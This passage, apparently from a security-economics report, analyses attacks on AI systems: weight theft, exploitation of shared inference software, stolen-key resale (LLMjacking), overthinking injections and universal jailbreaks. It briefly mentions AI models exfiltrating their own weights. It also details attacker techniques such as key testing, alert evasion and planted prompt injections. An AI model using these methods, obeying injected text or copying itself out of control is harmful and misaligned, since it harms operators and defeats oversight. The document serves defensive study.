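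For models already on the market, value falls quickly. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag between leading models and open ones at four months. Suppose a stolen model's advantage over the best open one is worth $5 million a month at first and falls steadily to nothing after four months, for a total of $10 million. A thief who takes two months to get the model running would gain $2.5 million, a quarter of the total. A transfer limit that stretches the copying to 93 days would leave less than a tenth. The limit therefore reduces V as well as s.

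Open models lag by four months on average, but the gap may be larger in particular skills. They might catch up in general conversation, for example, but remain well behind in finding software flaws, so a thief who wanted that skill would still have a reason to steal the weights.

### Would profit-seeking criminals steal frontier weights?

An obvious way for a thief to profit is to sell answers from the stolen model. The thief would have to match the price of unofficial resellers, which is $3 per million tokens based on the earlier $15 price and 80% discount.

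Sixteen chips producing 10,000 tokens a second around the clock bring in $108 an hour. Chips and staff cost $94 an hour, which leaves $14. If the theft cost $1 million, the upper limit for a crime syndicate in RAND's classification, the thief would need eight years to recover the money, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

A larger business does better because the two engineers can look after more chips. Ten groups of 16 chips would make a profit of about $550 an hour and recover the $1 million in 75 days, but the thief would have to sell 8.6 billion tokens every day. If demand were half that, the profit would fall back to about $14 an hour. If only one attempted theft in five succeeded, each success would have to earn $5 million. That would take over a year at full capacity, and open models would have caught up well before then.

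These figures depend heavily on the assumed price and speed. A thief who could charge $10 per million tokens would make about $3,100 an hour at full capacity and earn $5 million in a little over two months. But buyers seem unlikely to pay that much when resellers offer the genuine model for $3. Banerjee also doubts that thieves could compete with the original company, which buys computing on a far larger scale. Banerjee's one exception is an unreleased model, though the company could respond by releasing it and undercutting the thief. The company seems less likely to do this if it held the model back because it was dangerous. A criminal who stole such a model would have no legal competitor and might sell to other criminals who could pay more than $3.

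Such a business would also be easy to notice. It needs 160 expensive chips and a steady stream of customers, any of whom might work for the original company. The company could recognise its own model, for instance if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Brown and colleagues found that hidden marks in the weights are a cheap and reasonably robust way to trace a stolen copy. Neither method recovers the file, but both could help the police and lead chip-rental companies to close the thief's accounts.

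Selling the weight file avoids the cost of running the model. Banerjee suggests that another country might pay over $100 million, but is unsure the weights would be worth that much and assumes that only countries trying to build the most advanced AI would be interested, which makes the market very small. The seller also has to prove that the file is genuine without handing it over, and any buyer could then compete with the seller by reselling copies. A gang that already had a state buyer would have a much better business, but it would mostly be working for that state rather than selling on the open market.

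On these estimates, most criminals looking for profit have better options than stealing the weights. Stolen access to the hosted model gives them the same answers without having to provide the chips and staff to run it. If they need a model without safeguards, they can modify an open one.

### States, rivals and extortionists

A state can benefit from stolen weights without selling anything. If having the model four months earlier is worth $500 million to its government, a $10 million operation makes sense even at a 5% chance of success. A state may also have its own chips and engineers, which would lower the extra cost of running the model. Its main reasons for restraint are political. Banerjee notes that publishing the weights would harm the state diplomatically, because it would reveal who had stolen them. The victim would also tighten its security, so a state might get only one chance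 and prefer to wait for a more capable model.

A rival company can use the stolen model in its own research, or train its own model on the stolen model's answers without paying for queries. It already has the staff and chips to run the model, so it avoids most of the running costs. But it has more to lose than a gang. An employee could report the theft, and a court might stop the company from selling anything built with the stolen weights. These risks are smaller if the rival is in a country that won't enforce the victim's claims.

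A thief could threaten to publish the weights unless the company pays. The thief needs no chips or customers, and the company has more to lose than anyone else. Suppose a theft costs $1 million and succeeds one time in five, and a quarter of victims pay. The thief must then demand more than $20 million to expect a profit. A company that earns billions could afford this, but it has good reasons to refuse. It can't verify that the thief has deleted every copy, and the threat weakens as open models catch up. If publication would endanger the public, the company might feel more pressure to pay, but the police would also try harder to find the thief. Extortion still looks like the most plausible reason for an ordinary criminal gang to steal frontier weights.

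Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out of a company's control as a form of insider threat. A small resale market would not deter such a model. Limits on outbound data would slow it down just as they would a human thief, although it would probably also need somewhere to run.

### Known leaks and intrusions

In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither leak fits the pattern of a gang that spends heavily on a break-in and then sells the files, since nobody could charge much for them once they were public.

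In other reported intrusions, the attackers did not get the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. It also describes how, in April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group could use the model, but the paper does not report that the group copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if the weights had been stolen.

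None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading company's weight files by outside hackers, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company might not know about it.

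## Exploiting inference software that many operators share

Stealing a leading model's weights usually means an expensive operation against one company. An attacker who targets popular inference software pays once to find a flaw and can then use it on every server that runs the software, regardless of who owns the server. Attacking each additional server may cost only a few cents, so the attack meets Herley's test for a scalable attack about as well as phishing does.

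Finding targets is also easier than it was for Herley's fraudsters, who had to guess whom to attack. A scanning program can try every address in a range, and the replies show which machines run the software. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign of this kind against ComfyUI, a program for generating images. The attackers' scanner continuously sweeps the address ranges of the major cloud providers, according to The Hacker News' *Over 1,000 Exposed ComfyUI Instances* (2026). The operators of NadMesh, a network of hijacked computers, scan AI services first. According to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026), they also keep "conversion funnel" statistics, which online shops use to see how many visitors become buyers.

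What an attacker gains depends on the program.

| Program | What it does | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang | Open-source servers for language models | The loaded weights, users' requests and the server's chips |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA's software for running language models quickly on its chips | The same |
| Triton Inference Server | NVIDIA's server for many kinds of model | Every model on the server and the data that users send to it |
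| Ollama | Runs open models on a user's own machine | Free answers, and sometimes keys and other users' conversations |
| Ray | Spreads work across a group of machines, called a cluster | Every machine in the cluster |
| LiteLLM | A gateway that passes requests to different model providers | The operator's keys for all those providers |

Many of these servers run open models, so the chips and keys are worth more to a thief than the weights.

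### One mistake in six programs

The parts of a model server send each other messages. Several projects used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and pickle, a Python format for storing data, for this. Opening a pickle can run any commands its author put in it. This is safe if only the server's own programs can send messages, but otherwise an attacker can use it to take over the server. In 2024, the security firm Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack opened pickles from the network without checking who had sent them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the firm then found nearly the same code in other projects.

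| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a new, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on each message's origin in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Only incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix when Oligo published |

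The projects had copied code from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both. Suppose the first discovery costs $50,000 and adapting the attack to each of the other five programs costs $5,000. Working attacks on all six then cost $75,000, compared with $300,000 for six separate discoveries.

Copied code also makes detection a weaker defence. Meta's fix protected only Llama Stack, and anyone who read it could learn what to look for in other programs. The developers of vLLM and TensorRT-LLM took another seven months to fix theirs. This delay is dangerous. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers often start exploiting flaws in open-source AI software as soon as the fixes appear in the public code.

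Oligo Security demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max but gave no example of criminals using it. It also searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends and found thousands of connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the count is a poor estimate of how many model servers were at risk.

### Reachable, vulnerable and compromised servers

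A server is *reachable* if it accepts connections from the internet, *vulnerable* if its version or settings let an attacker in, and *compromised* once one has got in. Scans mostly count reachable servers, but the profit formula uses the number that an attacker can take over.

The most careful count is in *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne) and Censys, which scans the internet. Over 293 days, the study found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries that were reachable from the internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the owner of each host, or whoever set it up, had changed a setting.

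The total covers the whole period, and far fewer hosts were reachable on a typical day. About 36% appeared only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. About 23,000 is therefore a better estimate of the number of targets for an attacker who wants computing power for weeks. For some purposes, a reachable host is useful even without a flaw to exploit, because anyone can send it requests for spam or phishing text while the owner pays for the electricity.

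Anyscale, which develops Ray, designed it for private networks, so it originally required no login and ran any job that a visitor submitted. In 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described attackers who used this to mine cryptocurrency. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the number of reachable Ray servers had grown from a few thousand to over 200,000 by November 2025. They took this count from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and elsewhere give a figure of over 230,000. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

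Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives a higher figure for Ollama, about 300,000. Cyera's researchers found that a flaw in Ollama's model-file loader let a stranger read the server's memory.

| Count | Reachable | Vulnerable | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, SentinelLABS | 175,108 over 293 days | No figure | No figure |
| Ollama, Cyera | About 300,000 | Those without the February 2026 update; number unknown | No figure |
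| Ray, early 2024 | Thousands | No separate figure | Hundreds of clusters, each with many machines |
| Ray, November 2025 | Over 200,000 | An unstated portion | An unstated portion |
| ComfyUI, April 2026 | Over 1,000 | No figure | No figure |

### How long servers stay open

Ollama's developers released a fix on 25 February 2026, ten weeks before Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). This gave owners time to update before most attackers knew about the flaw. But owners who had not heard of it had little reason to hurry, and an attacker could have found it by comparing the old code with the new.

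If operators patched at the rate in Allodi and colleagues' research, where 90% of systems get a patch within about six months, about 42% of the 300,000 servers, or roughly 125,000, would still have lacked the update when Cyera made its announcement. The true share could be quite different, because that rate describes organisations and many Ollama hosts are on home networks.

Ray users had no patch to install for its missing login. Researchers reported this and four other flaws in 2023, and Oligo Security says Anyscale fixed the other four. Anyscale disputed the missing login, arguing that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that users must keep strangers out. It planned to add a login later but warned that doing so was complicated and could break existing systems. Anyscale's position on who is responsible is reasonable, but it left many users unprotected. Some setup guides opened Ray's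 control panel to outside connections, and many security scanners ignore flaws marked as disputed.

Oligo says attackers had at least seven months to use the machines before it exposed the first campaign, but the evidence for the starting date is thin. The first miner its researchers saw dates from 21 February 2024, and they infer the earlier start from an attacker's server that had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. The evidence that the weakness lasted is much stronger, because attackers were still using it in November 2025.

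### Following the money in ShadowRay 2.0

The second Ray campaign shows how attackers make money from a flaw. The attackers first sent a harmless test command to Ray servers across the internet. Any server that ran it contacted an address the attackers were watching, and they added that server to their list of targets. They then submitted a job that counted each target's processors and looked for graphics chips. At first they wanted machines with at least four processors, and later at least eight. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in the cluster, and installed cryptocurrency miners.

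Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that the attacks had been going on since September 2024. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers ranked first among more than 100 miners in one mining pool, but the pool's size is unknown, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much they earned. Lumelsky and Elbaz report regular payouts but give no total.

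We can't use the cost of a victim's hardware to estimate this missing figure. Oligo estimated that the machines compromised in the first campaign might be worth almost a billion dollars, but mining earns only a small fraction of what a machine costs to rent. If it earned more than the rent, people would rent servers to mine on. The calculation below uses an ordinary server with eight processors.

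| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $5,000 | Assumed: 100 hours of work at $50 an hour |
| Variable cost per server | $1 | Assumed |
| Rental price of the server | $8.40 a day | Assumed: 35 cents an hour |
| Mining income as a share of rent | 2% | Assumed |
| Share of the server used | 60% | Reported by Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| Time before the owner removes the miner | 60 days | Assumed |

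The attackers' fixed cost was low because they used published attack code for Ray, hosted their programs on free services and apparently had a language model write some of those programs. Their variable cost was low partly because compromised clusters searched for more clusters to attack, at the victims' expense.

Under these assumptions, each server earns the attackers about $6, or $5 after the variable cost, so they break even after 1,000 servers. Each victim loses about $300 worth of computing power, or less if the server would otherwise have been idle. If mining earned only 0.5% of the rent, the attackers would make about 50 cents per server and need 10,000 servers to break even. At the 2% rate, the cluster with more than a thousand machines would bring in about $5,900, enough to cover the whole fixed cost by itself.

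Running a miner at 60% of full power reduces its hourly earnings but makes it harder to notice. It earns more in total if it lasts over two-thirds longer than one running at full power. Akamai describes a miner on Ollama servers with a 50% limit, which would have to last twice as long as a full-power miner to earn the same amount.

An owner who finds the miner can clean up one cluster, but the attackers keep the rest. Even removing the attackers' own accounts did little to stop them. On 5 November, GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the account that supplied their programs, but by 10 November they were back on a similar site, GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

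Rival criminals may have cost the attackers more. Several groups were attacking the same clusters, and the attackers' programs shut down rival miners and blocked connections to rival mining pools. A cheap attack on a public weakness is easy to copy, so newcomers drive down what each group earns. Profits also fall quickly when miners run for less time. If a miner lasted only ten days, an ordinary server would earn about $1, just enough to cover its variable cost.

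### Stolen data and keys

Attackers can fall back on mining on almost any server, but some servers hold data worth far more. In the second Ray campaign, the attackers took passwords that gave full control of a company's production database. Another server was connected to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen proprietary models, but they present clearer evidence of access than of theft.

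If one server in 500 held passwords that a buyer would pay $1,000 for, the attackers in the example would earn an extra $2 per server on average and break even after 715 servers. Gateways should be more profitable to attack, because an operator puts the keys for several model providers in one place.

Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes target* (2026) describes three break-ins that show how attackers adapt to what they find. On a LiteLLM gateway, the attackers collected keys and database passwords, installed a cryptocurrency miner, and used the passwords to copy more keys from the database. On RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents, they changed the program to send them every new key a user entered, but installed no miner. On Kestra, which runs automated tasks, they mined cryptocurrency and searched for passwords belonging to other programs on the same machine.

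Attackers can estimate a gateway's value with very little effort. Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days and saw attackers ask the model behind a gateway for its name. The answer helps them decide whether to steal the key, run requests through the gateway at the owner's expense, or move on. Wiz also notes that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks on LiteLLM. A ransom could be worth thousands of times as much as two months of mining on the same machine.

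Other honeypots show how often attackers try. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) counted almost 3,000 attempts to steal a gateway's keys, from just over 20 addresses. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) recorded 91,403 attack sessions on fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures measure attempts on decoys, not how many real servers were compromised, but they suggest that an attempt costs very little. Honeypots also help raise the probability of detection, because they have no real users and any visit is suspicious. In 2003, when volunteers ran honeypots, Schechter and Smith proposed paying for them through rewards from software makers.

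In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts something that operators download, and so doesn't have to search for servers. In the first Ray campaign, Oligo found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A thief could have used them to replace a company's models with harmful versions, which users would have installed themselves. The variable cost of such an attack is close to zero, but a single alert user can get the file removed for everybody. If 5,000 people a day download it and the site removes it after six hours, the attacker reaches 1,250 of them. Attackers therefore gain a lot from hiding their code well. Wiz reports that in recent supply-chain attacks they have put it in folders that seem to belong to an AI coding tool.

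### Escapes between cloud customers

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine and keep each in a *container*, which is supposed to isolate it from the others. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA's chips. A customer could use a specially prepared container to take control of the whole machine, including other customers' models and data.

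The attacker first needs access to a container, but on a shared cloud anyone can open an account and rent one. If the machine holds eight other customers, an attacker who escapes the container reaches all eight for the price of a short rental.

An attacker can't normally choose which customers share their machine. Suppose a particular victim uses one machine in 1,000, and the cloud company places each new container at random. At $2 per placement, finding the victim would cost about $2,000 on average, which is cheap for anyone who wants the victim's model weights. But if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of alerting the cloud company, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of making 1,000 attempts unnoticed. Once alerted, the cloud company could repair all its machines at once. Customers who rent whole machines don't share them with anyone, so this attack mostly threatens smaller customers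 and services that run many people's models on shared chips.

Container escapes can also matter when all the containers have the same owner. In the Kestra break-in, the attackers reached the program that manages containers and read the settings of the other containers on that machine. Operators often store passwords in those settings.

### Whether operators should share software

SentinelLABS calls the reachable Ollama hosts a "monoculture" because so many run the same few models in the same format. 48% of the hosts run models compressed in the same way, so a flaw in how those models handle text could affect tens of thousands of hosts at once. Nobody has reported such a flaw, but the one Cyera discovered had a similarly wide reach because it affected every version of Ollama before the fix.

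Operators can make these attacks less profitable by using different programs. Suppose 100,000 servers run the same program, a flaw costs $50,000 to find, and each server earns the attacker $5 after variable costs. The attacker makes a profit of $450,000. If the servers were divided equally among ten programs, a flaw in one program would bring in $50,000, which would only cover the cost of finding it.

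This assumes that small programs are as hard to break as large ones, but researchers tend to neglect small ones. If a flaw in each small program cost only $10,000 to find, an attacker could make $40,000 from each, or $400,000 from all ten, so variety would achieve very little.

Schechter and Smith favour varied defences but note that customised security tools are the most expensive. A company may get more protection for its money by adding unusual monitoring to a common model server than by writing its own server, because attackers can't practise on the monitoring beforehand.

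One fix to shared software can protect everyone who runs it, but only if the fix is complete and reaches all of them. SGLang's fixes were still incomplete, even though its users include xAI, NVIDIA and several large cloud companies, according to Oligo Security. Home users are hard to reach even when a fix exists. Of the Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS found, 56% were on consumer internet or other telecom networks, and nearly a fifth were on networks whose type it could not identify. A cloud company can disconnect a customer's dangerous server, but often nobody can do the same to a computer in somebody's home.

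A widely used program with active developers and automatic updates seems safer than ten neglected ones, as long as its operators keep it off the open internet. Copying code between projects is worse than relying on either. An operator who chose SGLang to avoid depending on vLLM still inherited vLLM's mistake and had to wait for a separate fix.

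## Stolen accounts and forced computing bills

An attacker who has stolen a customer's key can use a model at the customer's expense without breaking into a server. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this *LLMjacking* in 2024. Attackers can also run up computing bills with text that makes a model do much more work than usual.

### From a leaked key to a paying customer

Developers sometimes leave keys in public code, and malware also copies keys from infected computers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. The data contained dozens of working keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service.

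A key can also become valuable to attackers after its owner has published it. Security researchers found 2,863 working Google keys on the public web that could be used to send requests to Google's Gemini models, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*. Many originally only identified a project in services such as Google Maps. Once somebody added Gemini to the project, anyone who copied the key could run up the owner's AI bill.

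The thief then tests the keys. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* reports that some thieves request only a single token of output, too little to trigger alerts about unusual use. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes scripts that test many keys at once and record which models each can use. Testing a million keys takes hardly more effort than testing a thousand, so this step is scalable by Herley's criterion.

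A thief who controls a whole cloud account can also change its settings. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found attackers switching on models the owner had never enabled and turning off the logs of requests and answers. According to Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, attackers can use stolen developer accounts to remove billing limits and disable alerts.

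Resellers put the working keys behind a *reverse proxy*, a server that forwards each customer's request using one of the stolen keys. If an owner revokes a key, the proxy switches to another. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* explains that operators pool dozens or hundreds of keys so that no single bill attracts attention.

### Resale prices and victims' bills

In early 2025, Sysdig found a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. A year later, Cohen and Fogel's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) described a marketplace that charged 40% to 60% less than the official price. Kirk and Uren both report discounts of 70% to 90%, and LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, gives a maximum discount of 97%. The service Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with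 cloud bills* (2026).

Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night, which is better evidence against it than its low price. Google's researchers think Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys, because a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. But Kirk found a service called Poison Claude, which had nearly 900 active users and offered cheap access another way, by hoarding the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud accounts.

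The best-known estimates of victims' losses give the largest bills an attacker could cause by using an account heavily all day, not observed losses or attackers' income. In May 2024, Sysdig calculated that an undetected attack could cost the owner of one account over $46,000 a day. That September, it raised the figure to over $100,000 for newer models.

The two estimates were ceilings only for the models and usage limits Sysdig considered. Sysdig also reported a victim who lost $30,000 in three hours, a faster rate than either estimate. In a case from Google's 2026 investigation, a thief supplying Jet Night made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 per call.

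The proxy that sold access for $30 shows that a victim's bill is a poor guide to the thief's income. It handled 2.2 billion tokens in four and a half days. The proxy's counter put the cost at $21,868 by treating every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig's estimate of $49,596 used the average of the two prices, as if half the tokens were output. Requests averaged about 16,700 tokens, and the most used model, Claude 3 Opus, could write only about 4,000 tokens per answer, so the true cost was probably closer to the lower figure.

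Even at the lower figure, the victims would lose about $143,000 in 30 days, as much as 4,800 subscribers would pay. The proxy had 18 users when Sysdig recorded its figures. Its total number of subscribers is unknown, but it probably earned much less than its victims lost. The load was less evenly spread than Dark Reading's explanation suggests. Two-thirds of the tokens went to Claude models on Amazon's cloud, for which the proxy listed only one key, though it may have used others earlier.

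The size of the whole market is even harder to measure. Cohen and Fogel's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. That figure counts attempts rather than victims, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a group outside the marketplace's operation.

### When a stolen key pays for itself

The service is already running and the victim pays for the answers, so forwarding another request costs the reseller almost nothing until the owner or provider blocks the key.

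Suppose a reseller buys a key for $100 and spends $10 a day on a proxy. Customers send 150 million tokens a day through the key. The provider bills the key's owner an average of $10 per million tokens, and the reseller charges customers $2, an 80% discount.

| Time until the key stops working | Victim's bill | Reseller's income | Reseller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $250 | $50 | −$52 |
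| 1 day | $1,500 | $300 | $190 |
| 4 days | $6,000 | $1,200 | $1,060 |
| 30 days | $45,000 | $9,000 | $8,600 |

The reseller recovers the price of the key after about eight hours. If the reseller also spent $5,000 on setting up the business, five keys that each lasted four days would cover it. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* reports that, according to Google, the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. If the key in this example cost $200, it would need to last about 17 hours for the reseller to break even on it.

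Revoking a stolen key quickly is less effective when the thief can use it very quickly. With ten times as many tokens a day, the $100 key would pay for itself in 48 minutes. Ordinary customers may not want that many answers, but a company collecting them for distillation might. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, too fast for any security team to have revoked the key, before a rate limit slowed the attack.

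Some thieves use the keys themselves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool that searches other people's systems for flaws. Its buyer supplies stolen keys, a list of targets and a spending limit. The value per use then includes both what the attacker finds and the saving on the AI bill. Kirk adds that using somebody else's account makes the attacker harder to trace.

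### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Resellers also risk legal action. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which used leaked customer credentials to access AI services, including Microsoft's. The group altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. Some members built the tools, and others adapted them and supplied them to users.

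Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. One message described a proxy with over 3,500 users, but its sender may have had reason to exaggerate.

This was a civil lawsuit, though Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the US and elsewhere. Microsoft believes the case strongly deterred the group's members. The seizure disrupted their business, but the large thefts of 2026 suggest the case did little to deter other groups.

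### Inputs that make a model overwork

The second attack doesn't require a stolen key. Its efficiency depends on the *cost ratio*:

cost ratio = (extra amount the victim spends)/(amount the attacker spends).

A ratio of 20 means that every dollar the attacker spends costs the victim $20. An attacker who pays the normal price for each token usually can't get a ratio above 1 against the provider, because the provider charges more than it spends on computing. The attack works better when somebody else pays, for example when a shop offers a free chatbot or a company's model reads web pages that the attacker can edit.

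*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested the web-page version on reasoning models by hiding difficult but harmless problems in text that a model would consult to answer a user's question. The model spent extra tokens on the hidden problem but still answered the question, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack. The paper reported slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another.

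The cost ratio of an attack that slows a model 46 times also depends on how much the attacker spends and how many models read the text. Suppose an ordinary answer uses 500 reasoning tokens at $10 per million, or half a cent. If the attack multiplies this by 46, the answer costs 23 cents. An attacker who spends $50 to plant text that affects 10,000 answers costs the victims an extra $2,250, a ratio of 45. If the text affects only 100 answers, the victims pay an extra $22.50, which is less than the attacker spent. The attack is scalable because the attacker pays nothing more when additional models read the text.

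Agents that resend their earlier work at each step may run up even larger bills. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, gives the total input over n steps as

ns₀ + pn(n − 1)/2,

where s₀ is the length of the first prompt and p is the number of tokens added at each step. With s₀ at 200 and p at 120, 20 steps use 26,800 input tokens and 40 steps use 101,600. Doubling the steps therefore nearly quadruples the input. In 3,000 real multi-step plans, the input always grew in roughly this way, and typically faster than the formula predicts. Besanson was studying ordinary costs, but the same growth would make it expensive if an attacker's text sent an agent round in circles. Summarising earlier work instead of sending all of it would reduce the damage.

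The attacker doesn't receive the money the victim loses. In the profit formula n(v − c) − F, v is zero, so every use adds to the attacker's loss unless they have another reason to want the damage. A competitor might want to make a rival's free service too expensive to run, and an activist might want to punish a company. A criminal could demand payment to stop, but a victim who can cap its spending has little reason to pay.

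CrowdStrike calls deliberately running up a victim's bill "cost harvesting". It classified the attacks it observed in the year to June 2026 using a standard catalogue of attacks on AI, and says cost harvesting was the most common of the damaging techniques. The ranking is probably weak evidence of how often attackers plant text like that in OverThink, since a thief with a stolen key can also run up a bill on purpose. A large bill alone doesn't show whether the thief wanted to hurt the victim or was serving customers.

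### Spending limits and who pays

In February 2026, somebody used a Mexican startup's Google API key to run up a bill of $82,314 in 48 hours. The company normally spent $180 a month. The charges averaged about $1,700 an hour, so a cap of three times the company's normal monthly spending would have stopped the thief in about 19 minutes. Some Google customers can limit the number of requests and others can set budget alerts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, but an alert only helps if somebody sees it and acts.

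A spending cap limits a customer's bill but may shut down its service. A low cap also lets an attacker stop the service with fewer requests. The customer can reduce this problem by giving each user and program a separate limit, so that one stolen key or malicious user can't exhaust the whole budget. The accounts that developers use every day should not be able to raise these limits.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. In the worked example, a key that expired after an hour would earn the reseller $12.50, far less than its $100 price. But the Jet Night victim lost about $125,000 an hour, so expiry alone may not be enough. A thief may also be able to create new keys, as in CrowdStrike's case, where the attacker used a long-term key to obtain temporary ones.

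Limits on individual requests are more useful against inputs that make a model do excessive computation. A limit of 5,000 reasoning tokens would reduce the cost of the attacked answer in the earlier example from 23 cents to 5 cents, though it would also cut short the answers to some honest users' difficult questions. Limiting the number of requests wouldn't help, because each request could still be expensive.

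Besanson proposes checking the predicted cost of each action against the remaining budget before allowing it. In simulations, spending never exceeded the budget with this check, but it did in 91.5% of runs with a method that only discouraged spending. Unlike a firm limit on output, the check depends on predictions, so attackers might find inputs whose cost it underestimates. The tests did not include attackers.

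When prevention fails, the customer may have to pay. Google told the Mexican startup that its "shared responsibility" terms make customers responsible for protecting their keys. The startup was still hoping for a refund when Tom's Hardware reported the case. Unit 42 says victims have "very little recourse" to recover such charges. Providers bear the cost when fraudsters abuse free credits, and probably when a subscriber on a flat monthly fee causes a model to use excessive computation.

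Making customers pay for stolen use gives them a reason to protect their keys, but it weakens the provider's reason to stop suspicious spending, since the provider earns revenue from it. If providers refunded everything, some customers would be careless or falsely claim that their key was stolen. A fairer rule would limit a customer's liability to a cap they chose in advance, and the provider, which can enforce the cap, would absorb anything above it. Google has since said that it detects leaked keys and blocks them from using Gemini, which a provider can do for all its customers at once.

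## Inputs that work against every copy of a model

A web page that makes models overthink costs its author nothing extra when another model reads it. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do something its operator forbids, is also cheap to reuse, because it is text that anyone can copy for free. Copies of a model with the same weights respond to it similarly, though responses vary a little because most services pick a model's words partly at random. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts and each attempt costs 3 cents, a success costs about 10 cents on average.

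*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a *universal jailbreak* as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a particular field. *Transfer* means that an input developed on one model also works on another. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document, such as a web page or email, and a model follows them when it reads the document for someone else.

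Universal jailbreaks matter most for harmful projects with many steps. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak that worked 95% of the time would raise that chance to about 60%.

Jailbreaks can transfer between models, so an attacker who practises on a private copy of an open model may also find some that work on a different, hosted model. If each candidate costs $100 to find and one in 20 transfers, the first success costs $2,000 on average, and the hosted model's operator sees only about 20 attempts. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview, describes jailbreaks from small open models that worked directly on leading ones. Such examples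 show that transfer happens, but not how often. Transfer is probably least reliable when the hosted service runs separate filters, because the attacker's private copy doesn't include them.

### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

The best data on the fixed cost come from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests to a model and its answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

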